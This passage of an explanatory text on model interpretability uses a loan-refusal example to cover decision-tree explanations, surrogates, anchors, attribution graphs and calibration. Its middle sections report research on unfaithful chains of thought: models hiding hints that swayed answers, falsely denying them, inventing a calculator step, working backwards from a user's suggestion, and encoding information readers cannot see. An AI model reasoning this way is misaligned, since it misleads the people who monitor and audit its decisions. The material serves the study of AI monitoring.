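Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The measurements support a weaker claim, that it is unsafe to assume every test on a path was necessary for the result. A path of six tests with one unnecessary test is still readable, and removing that test takes a fraction of a second. The second row of the table also gives every possible combination of values equal weight, so it doesn't show how many real people receive a redundant explanation.

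A sufficient reason can also be longer than an applicant needs, because it must hold for every combination of the other features, including impossible ones. For example, a feature may stay in the reason only to rule out an applicant who is both a child and retired. Izza and colleagues describe a version of the method, written as logical constraints, that lets the analyst exclude impossible combinations.

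### Recognising equivalent trees

Trees that give the same output for every possible input are called predictively equivalent. One way to check for equivalence is to compare each path in one tree with each path in the other. The M-first and J-first trees have 24 such pairs, but the same applicant could follow both paths in only six of them. The outputs match in all six, so the trees are equivalent.

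McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, instead convert each tree into a minimal logical formula. They join the tests on each path with "and", join the paths that lead to the same decision with "or", and simplify the result. Both loan trees then give the same two statements:

- Refuse if M and D, or if M and J.
- Grant if not M, or if neither D nor J.

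They used this method to count duplicates among near-optimal trees, a Rashomon set like those discussed under feature rankings. They limited the trees to at most three tests per path and averaged the counts over five splits of each dataset.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | After removing pointless last splits | Distinct models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (acceptance of an offer) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
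| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Split-based importance differs between equivalent trees, as it does for the two loan trees. When an outcome is 1 only if two independent yes/no features are both 1, the feature tested second gets twice the importance of the one tested first, so swapping their order reverses the ranking. Counting equivalent trees separately also distorts any average over near-optimal trees, because a model that can be written as many different trees gets extra weight. McTavish and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a known answer, using the Rashomon Importance Distribution, a method that combines importance scores from many near-optimal trees. Removing duplicates moved its estimates closer to the truth for all three features, but a substantial error remained.

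The formula can also classify a case when a path cannot. If an application lacks the employment date, the J-first tree stops at its first test, even though an applicant with no missed payments is certain to receive the loan. McTavish and colleagues deleted each feature value with 50% probability and applied standard trees of depth three. With the formula, they could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as by following paths, and no way of filling in the missing values could have changed these predictions.

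Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, criticise the method on two grounds. The time and memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the tree, although other algorithms can do the same jobs in polynomial time. A model can also have several minimal formulas, so unless the software always chooses the same one, it may report two equivalent trees as different, though it never reports two different trees as equivalent. The exponential growth probably matters little for trees of depth three, since McTavish and colleagues designed the method for small trees. It matters more for an auditor with a large tree from an unknown source.

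### From one tree to hundreds

Many lenders would use an ensemble of hundreds of trees, such as a random forest. Each tree still has an exact path for the refused applicant. With 500 trees and six tests per path, the complete record has 3,000 tests. Joining them with "and" gives a true statement, but it is too long to read and may describe almost nobody else. Shortening it is also harder, because the path through one tree no longer determines the ensemble's decision.

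**Path contributions** reduce this record to one number per feature. At each step down a tree, the average risk of the cases that reach that point changes, and the method credits the change to the feature just tested. It then averages each feature's credits over the trees, or adds them if the ensemble adds its trees' outputs. For a small ensemble that averages the two loan trees, the results are:

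| | M | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-first tree | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| J-first tree | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Average of the two trees | +0.225 | +0.15 | +0.025 |
| Shapley values | +0.258 | +0.108 | +0.033 |

Every row adds up to 0.40, the difference between the applicant's risk and the average. Each tree uses one of the six orders in which the three features could be revealed, while TreeSHAP accounts for all six. Path contributions are therefore quick to compute but depend on the order in which each tree tests the features. They account exactly for the total score, but they no longer record the decision because they replace the tests with numbers, and readers cannot recover the thresholds or the combinations of conditions from the totals.

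**A surrogate tree** is a small tree trained to imitate a larger model, using the model's outputs as labels instead of real outcomes. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the model, often measured as the percentage of cases in which the two make the same decision.

Suppose the surrogate for the loan model has one test and refuses everyone who has missed a payment. Its decisions differ from the model's only for applicants with a missed payment, low debt and an older job, so its fidelity is 87.5%. A surrogate that refuses only people with both a missed payment and high debt also has a fidelity of 87.5%. The two surrogates give the refused applicant different reasons, and their fidelity scores can't be used to choose between them.

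Fidelity also depends on whether decisions or scores are compared. If the first surrogate reports average risks of 0.60 and 0.20 instead of decisions, it accounts for only 57% of the variation in the lender's scores. Even a high rate of agreement may not mean much, because a surrogate that grants every loan would agree with this lender 62.5% of the time. It would agree 95% of the time with a lender that refuses one applicant in twenty.

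A surrogate's path records exactly how the surrogate reached its decision, but only approximates the original model. The two may reach the same decision for different reasons. If they matched on every possible input, they would be predictively equivalent, and the surrogate's sufficient reasons would also be correct for the original, although its path would still not be the one the original took.

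**Anchors** are rules that approximate sufficient reasons for a single decision. Two numbers describe each rule. Precision is the share of cases matching the rule that receive the same decision, and coverage is the share of all cases that match it. The method searches for a rule with high enough precision, often 95%, and prefers one with wide coverage. The candidates for the refused applicant include:

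| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| M | 75% | 50% |
| D | 50% | 50% |
| M and D | 100% | 25% |
| M and J | 100% | 25% |
| D and J | 50% | 25% |
| M, D and J | 100% | 12.5% |

A rule with 100% precision over all possible cases guarantees the decision, as a sufficient reason does. An anchor is an approximation if the user accepts a lower precision or the software estimates precision from a sample. Suppose the lender refuses everyone who missed a payment except the 4% who have both low debt and an older job. "Missed a payment" would then have a precision of 96% and could serve as an anchor despite those exceptions. A sample can also miss rare exceptions. If 2% of matching cases are exceptions, a random sample of 100 matching cases has a 13% chance of containing none.

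Izza and colleagues object that general-purpose methods such as anchors, LIME and SHAP do not guarantee logical correctness and are usually far slower than computing sufficient reasons for a tree. That comparison favours trees, because general-purpose methods also have to work on models with no paths to read.

A lender can sometimes avoid the problem by using a single tree. Ensembles are often the most accurate models on tabular data, but McTavish and colleagues cite evidence that well-optimised single trees can come close. Vidal and Ferry argue more broadly that when many models perform about equally well, developers can choose an inspectable one without giving up accuracy. A lender would have to test whether such a tree exists in its case.

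### Why the tree contains those tests

Even an exact path leaves out why the model tests those features at those thresholds. The answer lies in the training data and in choices made by the developer. Heile and colleagues search for trees with a low value of this objective, where γ (gamma) is the penalty for each leaf:

number of wrong predictions + γ × number of leaves

The penalty can determine whether a tree includes a test. Among 1,000 loan applicants, the job test in the M-first tree prevents about 25 wrong predictions and adds one leaf. With a penalty of 20, the test is worth keeping. With a penalty of 30, the tree without it has a lower total, and applicants with a missed payment, low debt and a new job would receive loans. A refused applicant's path does not show that the refusal depended on the penalty.

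A decision path also depends on how the program searched for a tree. With 20 yes/no features and a depth of four, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees, according to a calculation that Heile and colleagues cite. Traditional programs therefore choose one split at a time and never reconsider it, so a test may be in the tree only because an earlier split was a poor one. The exact threshold can also be arbitrary. If no past borrower had debt between 38% and 42% of income, every cut-off in that gap fits the records equally well. The path would show only the cut-off the program chose, and an applicant at 41% could be refused because of it.

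None of these procedures checks whether a feature causes the outcome. Suppose a large factory closed during the years covered by the lender's records, and many of its former workers had just started new jobs when they defaulted. The program could learn the job test from that event and keep applying it afterwards. Heile and colleagues suggest that users with a full set of near-optimal trees can choose one that agrees with their causal hypotheses. A lender can then reject a tree it has reason to distrust, but the hypotheses have to come from outside the tree.

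## Reasoning traces and internal pathways in neural networks

A neural network has no list of tests to read. For a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, an account of how it reached an output might come from three other sources. The model may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If the model works as an agent, using software tools to complete a task, a log can record its actions. This log can be as exact as a path through a decision tree, but it covers only what the agent did. Researchers can also trace the computation inside the network that led to a particular token.

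### Action logs

Suppose the lender hands its loan applications to an agent. The log for the refused applicant might contain four actions:

| Action | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the application | Applicant's number | High debt, new job, a covering letter |
| Request the credit file | Name and date of birth | One missed payment |
| Run the risk program | M yes, D yes, J yes | 0.80 |
| Send a refusal | Applicant's number | Sent |

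An auditor can use this log to confirm that the agent had the risk score before it refused, and that it never asked for a second credit file. Neither fact has to be estimated, provided that the software running the tools, rather than the model, writes the log.

The log does not explain why the agent chose each action. By the last step, the agent's input included the covering letter as well as the score. The refusal may have depended on the score, on a remark in the letter about a divorce, or on both, and the log would be identical in all three cases. Some systems require the agent to record a reason for each action, but the model generates that text too, so it has the same weaknesses as a chain of thought.

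A complete log lets a developer test the reason by replaying the last step with the same letter and a score of 0.20. If the agent still refuses, something other than the score was enough to cause a refusal. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the developer would need to run the replay many times.

### The hint experiment

Researchers use a similar change of input to test chains of thought:

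1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who took difficult questions from BIG-Bench Hard and biased the prompts, for example by suggesting an answer or by putting the correct answers to the sample questions in the same position each time. The biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

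Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues, used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a chain of thought discloses what influenced the answer.

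Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with published weights, several of them released around the start of 2026. For each of 498 questions, Young picked a wrong answer at random and pointed every hint to it. With the five kinds of hint that add text to the question, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint. It found that 69.7% did. The share ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, but model size made almost no difference.

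Young also used a second classifier, which searched for keywords and sent only the texts without a match to a panel of three other models. It gave a higher overall rate, 82.6%, and a very different order of hints:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
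| Tags in the question list this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the text then argues for the answer on other grounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument relied on the professor.

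Results for the same model also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the 2025 paper, 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit than the earlier ones, which may explain part of the increase. These percentages therefore aren't fixed properties of a model, and comparisons within one study are safer. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the hint's influence only 7% of the time, so reasoning training seems to help considerably.

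Many users see only the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the chain of thought does. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as models suppressing what they had recognized, which may be too strong, because a short answer leaves out most of a long chain of thought anyway.

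Planted hints are artificial, and chains of thought might be more reliable in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints. One sign is a model that gives the same answer to contradictory questions, such as "yes" to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", and supports it with different arguments. Something other than the stated arguments may be producing those answers. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

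### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiment confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network spreads its computation over too many parallel operations for any readable text to list them all.

One study took chains of thought that had failed the hint test, from three fairly small models, and tested them in other ways. One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the chain. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. Another test altered the model's weights so that it unlearned one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains suitable for this test contained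 a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

A third test separates the hint's effect into two parts. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

- Direct effect: the change in p when the hint is added to the question but the original chain of thought stays in place.
- Indirect effect: the change in p when the question has no hint but the chain of thought comes from a run that had one.

Suppose p is 0.10 with no hint anywhere. If adding the hint to the question raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If swapping in the other chain of thought raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25. Zaman and Srivastava measured these effects using chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The chains of thought therefore affected the answer,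 rather than just justifying one that was already determined.

Their results show that a text can affect the answer without mentioning the hint, but a text that affects the answer can still mislead the reader. If the professor's opinion leads the model to write a one-sided argument for answer B, and that argument makes B more likely, the indirect effect is positive, but a reader would conclude that the argument came first. For an auditor who wants to know whether the professor's opinion changed the answer, an incomplete text is as unhelpful as a false one. Incompleteness also doesn't excuse a false denial. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions reasoning models that wrote that they saw no hint in a question while using it.

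Zaman and Srivastava also generated more texts for each question. With 16 attempts, one model, Gemma-3-4B, had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. They take this as evidence that the hint was part of the reasoning but a single text had no room for it. However, a model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its texts would have an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 independent attempts, and a user normally gets one text. When the hint was in tags or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly helped the three small models.

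The language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and their findings did not change.

### Tasks that require written steps

Another reply to the hint experiment is that its tasks do not require the model to write anything about the hint, since copying a suggested answer takes one step. A language model runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so if a task needs a series of dependent calculations too long to complete within one token, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, and it should be harder for the model to reach the answer by one route while describing another.

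*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that written steps matter more for some models and tasks than for others. It measured how often an answer depended on an individual written step in 16 models, on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of reviews and solving school mathematics problems. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of the six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Writing out more reasoning does not ensure that the steps matter, since Grok-4's reasoning mode did worse than its ordinary mode on sentiment. The low figures may partly reflect easy tasks, because a capable model can classify a short review without writing out any steps.

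According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder for people to monitor. However, OpenAI thought the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Even when a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, readers may misunderstand that reasoning. Young cites an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt in which models encoded information in their chains of thought that human readers could not interpret. A necessary step may also start from an assumption that the model never explains. For example, an agent might have to write out a loan applicant's monthly budget to reach a decision. It could actually be using that arithmetic to decide, but might not explain why it assumed that the applicant's income would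 fall.

### Attribution graphs

To check a chain of thought against a network's internal computation, researchers need some record of that computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led to one token of output.

Language models generally use a design called a transformer, which has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token. The individual neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. The method gets around this as follows:

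1. Build a replacement model by training a second network to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. This network has up to 30 million units, of which only a few hundred are active for any one token. Many respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. (Researchers call these units "features", although they are inside the network and are not its inputs.)
2. Fit the replacement to one prompt. Copy the original model's attention patterns, and add an error term wherever the units fail to reproduce its numbers. On this prompt, the replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
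3. Draw the graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the error terms and the possible outputs. The value of an edge is the activity of the node it starts from, multiplied by the strength of the connection. A unit with an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1.0 to the next unit, whose total input is the sum of its incoming edges.
4. Prune the graph by keeping only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
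5. Group units with related meanings and label the groups by hand.
6. Test the graph by intervention. Suppress or replace a group of units in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the replacement may reach the same output by a different mechanism, as a surrogate tree can. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They asked it to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which helped produce "Austin", and the Dallas units also contributed to "Austin" directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas units with units for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the Texas step to reach its original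 answer.

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. The graph shows several calculations running in parallel. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to estimate the result at about 92. Another uses the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5 to get the last digit. The model combines these to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the units for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the units for the final 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same logic, so the graph is only approximately right.

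When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph contained no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The school method correctly gives 95, so checking the answer or the arithmetic could not have revealed that the model hadn't used it. However, the model gave this account after answering. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to get the answer.

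The same method can test a chain of thought. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model computed the square root of 64, as its chain of thought described. The model could not compute the cosine of 23423, and in one run its chain of thought described using a calculator, which it did not have. A log of the model's actions would have shown immediately that it had not used one.

In another run, the user suggested that a calculation involving the same cosine came to 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph shows that it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the result of a calculation. Changing the suggestion consistently made the chain of thought end at the new one, but the model got the square root right whatever the user suggested. The cosine text probably contributed to the final answer, so it could pass a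 test for indirect effects even though the cosine value came from the user's suggestion.

### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, by their own judgement, that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and they say that even in these cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

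Other measures compare the replacement with the original. The units for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement without error terms, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts. This test was fairly hard because it left out prompts for which the original's prediction was very confident. In one example graph for the same model, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt and the rest to error terms, which nobody can interpret.

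Pruning loses more. The default settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. One graph of how the model completes an acronym shows the trade-off. Completeness here is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
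| 27 | 0.58 |

In tests of single units, the influence that a graph predicted between two units had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching one of them off. This supports using graphs to choose which experiments to run. But when researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the differences between the two grew from layer to layer, so long chains of steps in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

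The graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. The cosine graph therefore doesn't explain why the model used the user's suggestion. Anthropic researchers have since begun to trace attention, though much of it remains unexplained.

The time required is a further obstacle for a lender. A graph covers one token, and Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand it, not including the interventions. A refusal letter may have hundreds of tokens. An investigator could trace only the token that contains the decision, but if the agent had already written several paragraphs of reasoning, much of the decision may have been made earlier.

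### What a model can put into words

The addition example raises the question of which parts of its own computation a model could report at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, address this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. At each layer, the network holds a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. A small change to an activation slightly changes the network's final layer, at that token and at later ones. The lens averages these effects over tokens and a thousand prompts:

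J = E [ ∂(final activation at the same or a later token) / ∂(activation at this layer) ]

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the network's usual output step ranks the words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging across prompts matters because an activation may lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. The lens picks out concepts the model is generally ready to put into words.

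At any moment, only a few such words are strongly active, and most of the network's internal representations lie outside this set. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed these word representations, models could still write fluently, parse their input and make many automatic inferences, but they struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

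Self-reports can therefore fail in two ways. The model may be unable to put some of its computation into words, and then asking more questions would not help. The rough estimate of 92 in the addition example may be one such case, though that is a guess. In other cases the information is available but does not appear in the text. Zaman and Srivastava found signs of this with an older tool, the logit lens. In chains of thought that never mentioned the professor, words from the hint still ranked among the top five at some points inside the network, often just before the model stated its answer or began a new step.

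There is also evidence that the representations a model can report affect its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, although the training never targeted that behaviour. Removing the representations added by the training largely reversed the improvement. A self-report can therefore draw on the same representations as the reasoning, so it is unreasonable to dismiss all self-reports as invention.

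If the lender asked its agent why it refused the applicant, the lens could help to check the reply. Finding "divorce" strongly active just before the decision would be a reason to investigate the covering letter, even if the agent mentioned only the risk score. Researchers would then have to suppress that representation and see whether the decision changed. Not finding the word would prove much less, because the basic lens covers only single-token concepts and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider it an incomplete picture even of what the model can report.

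## Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score indicates how likely a model's output is to be right, whereas feature attributions, decision paths and reasoning traces concern how the model reached it. Many models produce these scores automatically, but the scores are often poorly calibrated, so answers with a confidence of 0.80 may be right much more or less than 80% of the time.

### From a raw output to a probability

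Many models first compute a raw number, called a logit, which can take any value. For a yes/no outcome, the logistic function turns the logit z into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives 0.50, and a logit of 1.39 gives the refused applicant's 0.80. With more than two possible outcomes, neural networks usually apply the softmax function, which divides a total of 1 among them:

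pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose the lender's network distinguishes default, late repayment and repayment on time, and gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Software usually reports the largest as the confidence score.

Both functions produce numbers that look like probabilities, but the formulas don't ensure that these numbers match real frequencies. Doubling all of a yes/no model's logits would leave its predicted outcomes unchanged but raise the refused applicant's score from 0.80 to 0.94.

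The word "confidence" can also refer to different quantities. The last row of this table adds a stricter lender that refuses anyone with a risk of 0.15 or more:

| Default risk | Threshold | Decision | Confidence in the likelier outcome | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | refuse | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | refuse | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | grant | 0.80 | 0.30 |
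| 0.20 | 0.15 | refuse | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The stricter lender refuses the last applicant even though its software gives an 80% confidence score that this person will repay. A letter that reported a refusal "with 80% confidence" would be misleading, because the score refers to repayment. The distance from the threshold shows how far the score would have to move to change the decision, and is not a probability.

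### Measuring calibration

The calculations in earlier sections mostly treated the lender's risk estimates as correct. Suppose the lender checks them by lending to 800 applicants, 100 from each row of its table, and recording who defaults. This includes people it would normally refuse. Real lenders rarely do this, so they have little direct evidence about their highest scores. Credit researchers call attempts to fill that gap "reject inference."

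| Score | Applicants | Defaults | Observed rate | Gap | Share of applicants × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 125 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Total | 800 | 325 | 0.406 | | 0.056 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the score. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal. The lender's point for 0.80 lies below the diagonal and the point for 0.20 lies above it, so the scores are too extreme in both directions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents.

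The total in the last column is the expected calibration error (ECE), the most common summary of calibration. It sorts n cases into bins by score and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / n) × | observed rate in bin − average score in bin |

The lender's ECE is 0.056, and its largest single gap, the maximum calibration error, is 0.10.

The ECE depends on the bins. If all 800 applicants go into one bin, the average score is 0.40 and the observed rate is 0.406, so the ECE falls to 0.006. The overestimate at 0.80 and the underestimate at 0.20 nearly cancel. Two bins divided at 0.50 keep these errors separate, and the ECE is 0.056 again.

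Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. Real models produce thousands of different scores, so a narrow bin may contain few cases, and its observed rate will differ from the score by chance. With ten applicants in a bin, the average gap between a perfectly calibrated score of 0.60 and the observed rate is 0.12. With 100 applicants, it is 0.04. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and cases.

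The result also depends on which number the tester checks. Guo and colleagues test only the confidence in the predicted class, and *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) calls this top-class calibration. Full calibration is stricter because it covers the probability of every class. Suppose software gives 200 loan applicants a 0.80 probability of default and 70% of them default, while it gives another 200 a probability of 0.20 and 10% of them default. If the software predicts the likelier outcome for each person, its confidence is 0.80 for all 400 and it is right about 320 of them, or 80%. Its top-class calibration is perfect, but every estimate of default risk is 10 percentage points too high. A lender that uses these estimates to set interest rates therefore needs full calibration.

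### Calibration without separation

The lender could achieve perfect calibration by giving every applicant a score of 0.406, the overall default rate. The average score would equal the observed rate, so the ECE would be zero. But the scores would not distinguish between applicants, and with a threshold of 0.50 the lender would grant every loan. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, list this weakness as a reason to use other measures alongside ECE.

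One such measure is the Brier score, the same average squared error as in the permutation importance example. Lower values are better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base uncertainty

- The calibration term is the average squared gap between the score and the observed rate for people with that score.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed rate and the overall rate. It measures how well the scores separate people.
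- Base uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate. It depends only on the outcomes.

For the 800 applicants:

| Scores | Calibration term | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's | 0.0041 | 0.0415 | 0.2412 | 0.2038 |
| 0.406 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.2412 | 0.2412 |
| The observed rates: 0.70, 0.60 and 0.25 | 0 | 0.0415 | 0.2412 | 0.1997 |

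The lender's miscalibrated scores are much better than the calibrated but uninformative ones. Correcting them to the observed rates improves the Brier score only slightly, because most of the remaining error comes from people with the same score having different outcomes. Berta and colleagues explain that adjusting the scores after training can't improve how well they separate people, although a bad adjustment can make it worse. To separate people better, the lender would need a better model or more informative features.

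### How recalibration works

Recalibration learns a function that converts a trained model's scores into better-calibrated ones. It requires cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training. There are three standard methods:

1. **Platt scaling** multiplies each logit by a number a, adds a number b, and applies the logistic function to the result. It chooses a and b to make the observed outcomes as likely as possible.
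2. **Isotonic regression** replaces each score with an observed rate, under the condition that a higher score never receives a lower rate. If two neighbouring groups are in the wrong order, it merges them. For example, if 75 of the 100 applicants at 0.60 had defaulted, it would pool them with the 200 at 0.80 and give all 300 a score of 0.717.
3. **Temperature scaling** divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature T, before applying the logistic or softmax function. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

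Fitting each method to the 800 applicants gives:

| Original score | Observed rate | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling (T = 1.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.715 | 0.70 | 0.737 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.553 | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.253 | 0.25 | 0.263 |
| ECE | 0.056 before | 0.012 | 0 | 0.021 |

Isotonic regression appears perfect because this table tests it on the data used to fit it. It would carry any chance variation in the table's rates over to the scores of new applicants. Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, so it is less likely to fit noise, but it can't correct one score without moving the others. Here it makes the well-calibrated score of 0.60 slightly worse.

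Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. In the three-outcome example, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and default is still the most likely outcome. Scaling can still change a decision that depends on a threshold. A lender that refuses people whose predicted probability of default is 0.75 or more would refuse the applicant at 0.80 before scaling and accept the same person at 0.737 afterwards.

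### Image classifiers from 2017 to 2025

In 2017, Guo and colleagues drew attention to miscalibration in neural networks. Research from 2005 had found that the networks of that time were usually well calibrated on yes/no tasks. Guo and colleagues tested newer networks on images and text and found calibration errors of 4% to 10% on most datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a network with 110 layers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much older and less accurate design. The larger network was overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, a much more flexible method, increased the ECE to 25.5% because it had too many parameters to fit.

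Training can make networks overconfident. It penalizes a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. The penalty is 0.105 at a probability of 0.90 and 0.010 at 0.99, so a large network that already classifies nearly all its training cases correctly can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues saw this during training on CIFAR-100. The network's probabilities on test images became worse while its classification error fell from 29% to 27%. They did not claim to have proved the cause.

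Those tests used new images of the same kind as the training images. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when the data change. They blurred images and distorted them in 15 other ways, at five levels of intensity, without refitting the recalibration. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on adverts from tabular data supplied by the company Criteo, randomly replacing some of the categorical values. The table gives the median ECE over the altered versions of each dataset:

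| Method | ImageNet (photographs) | CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | Criteo (advert clicks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.102 | 0.127 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.113 |
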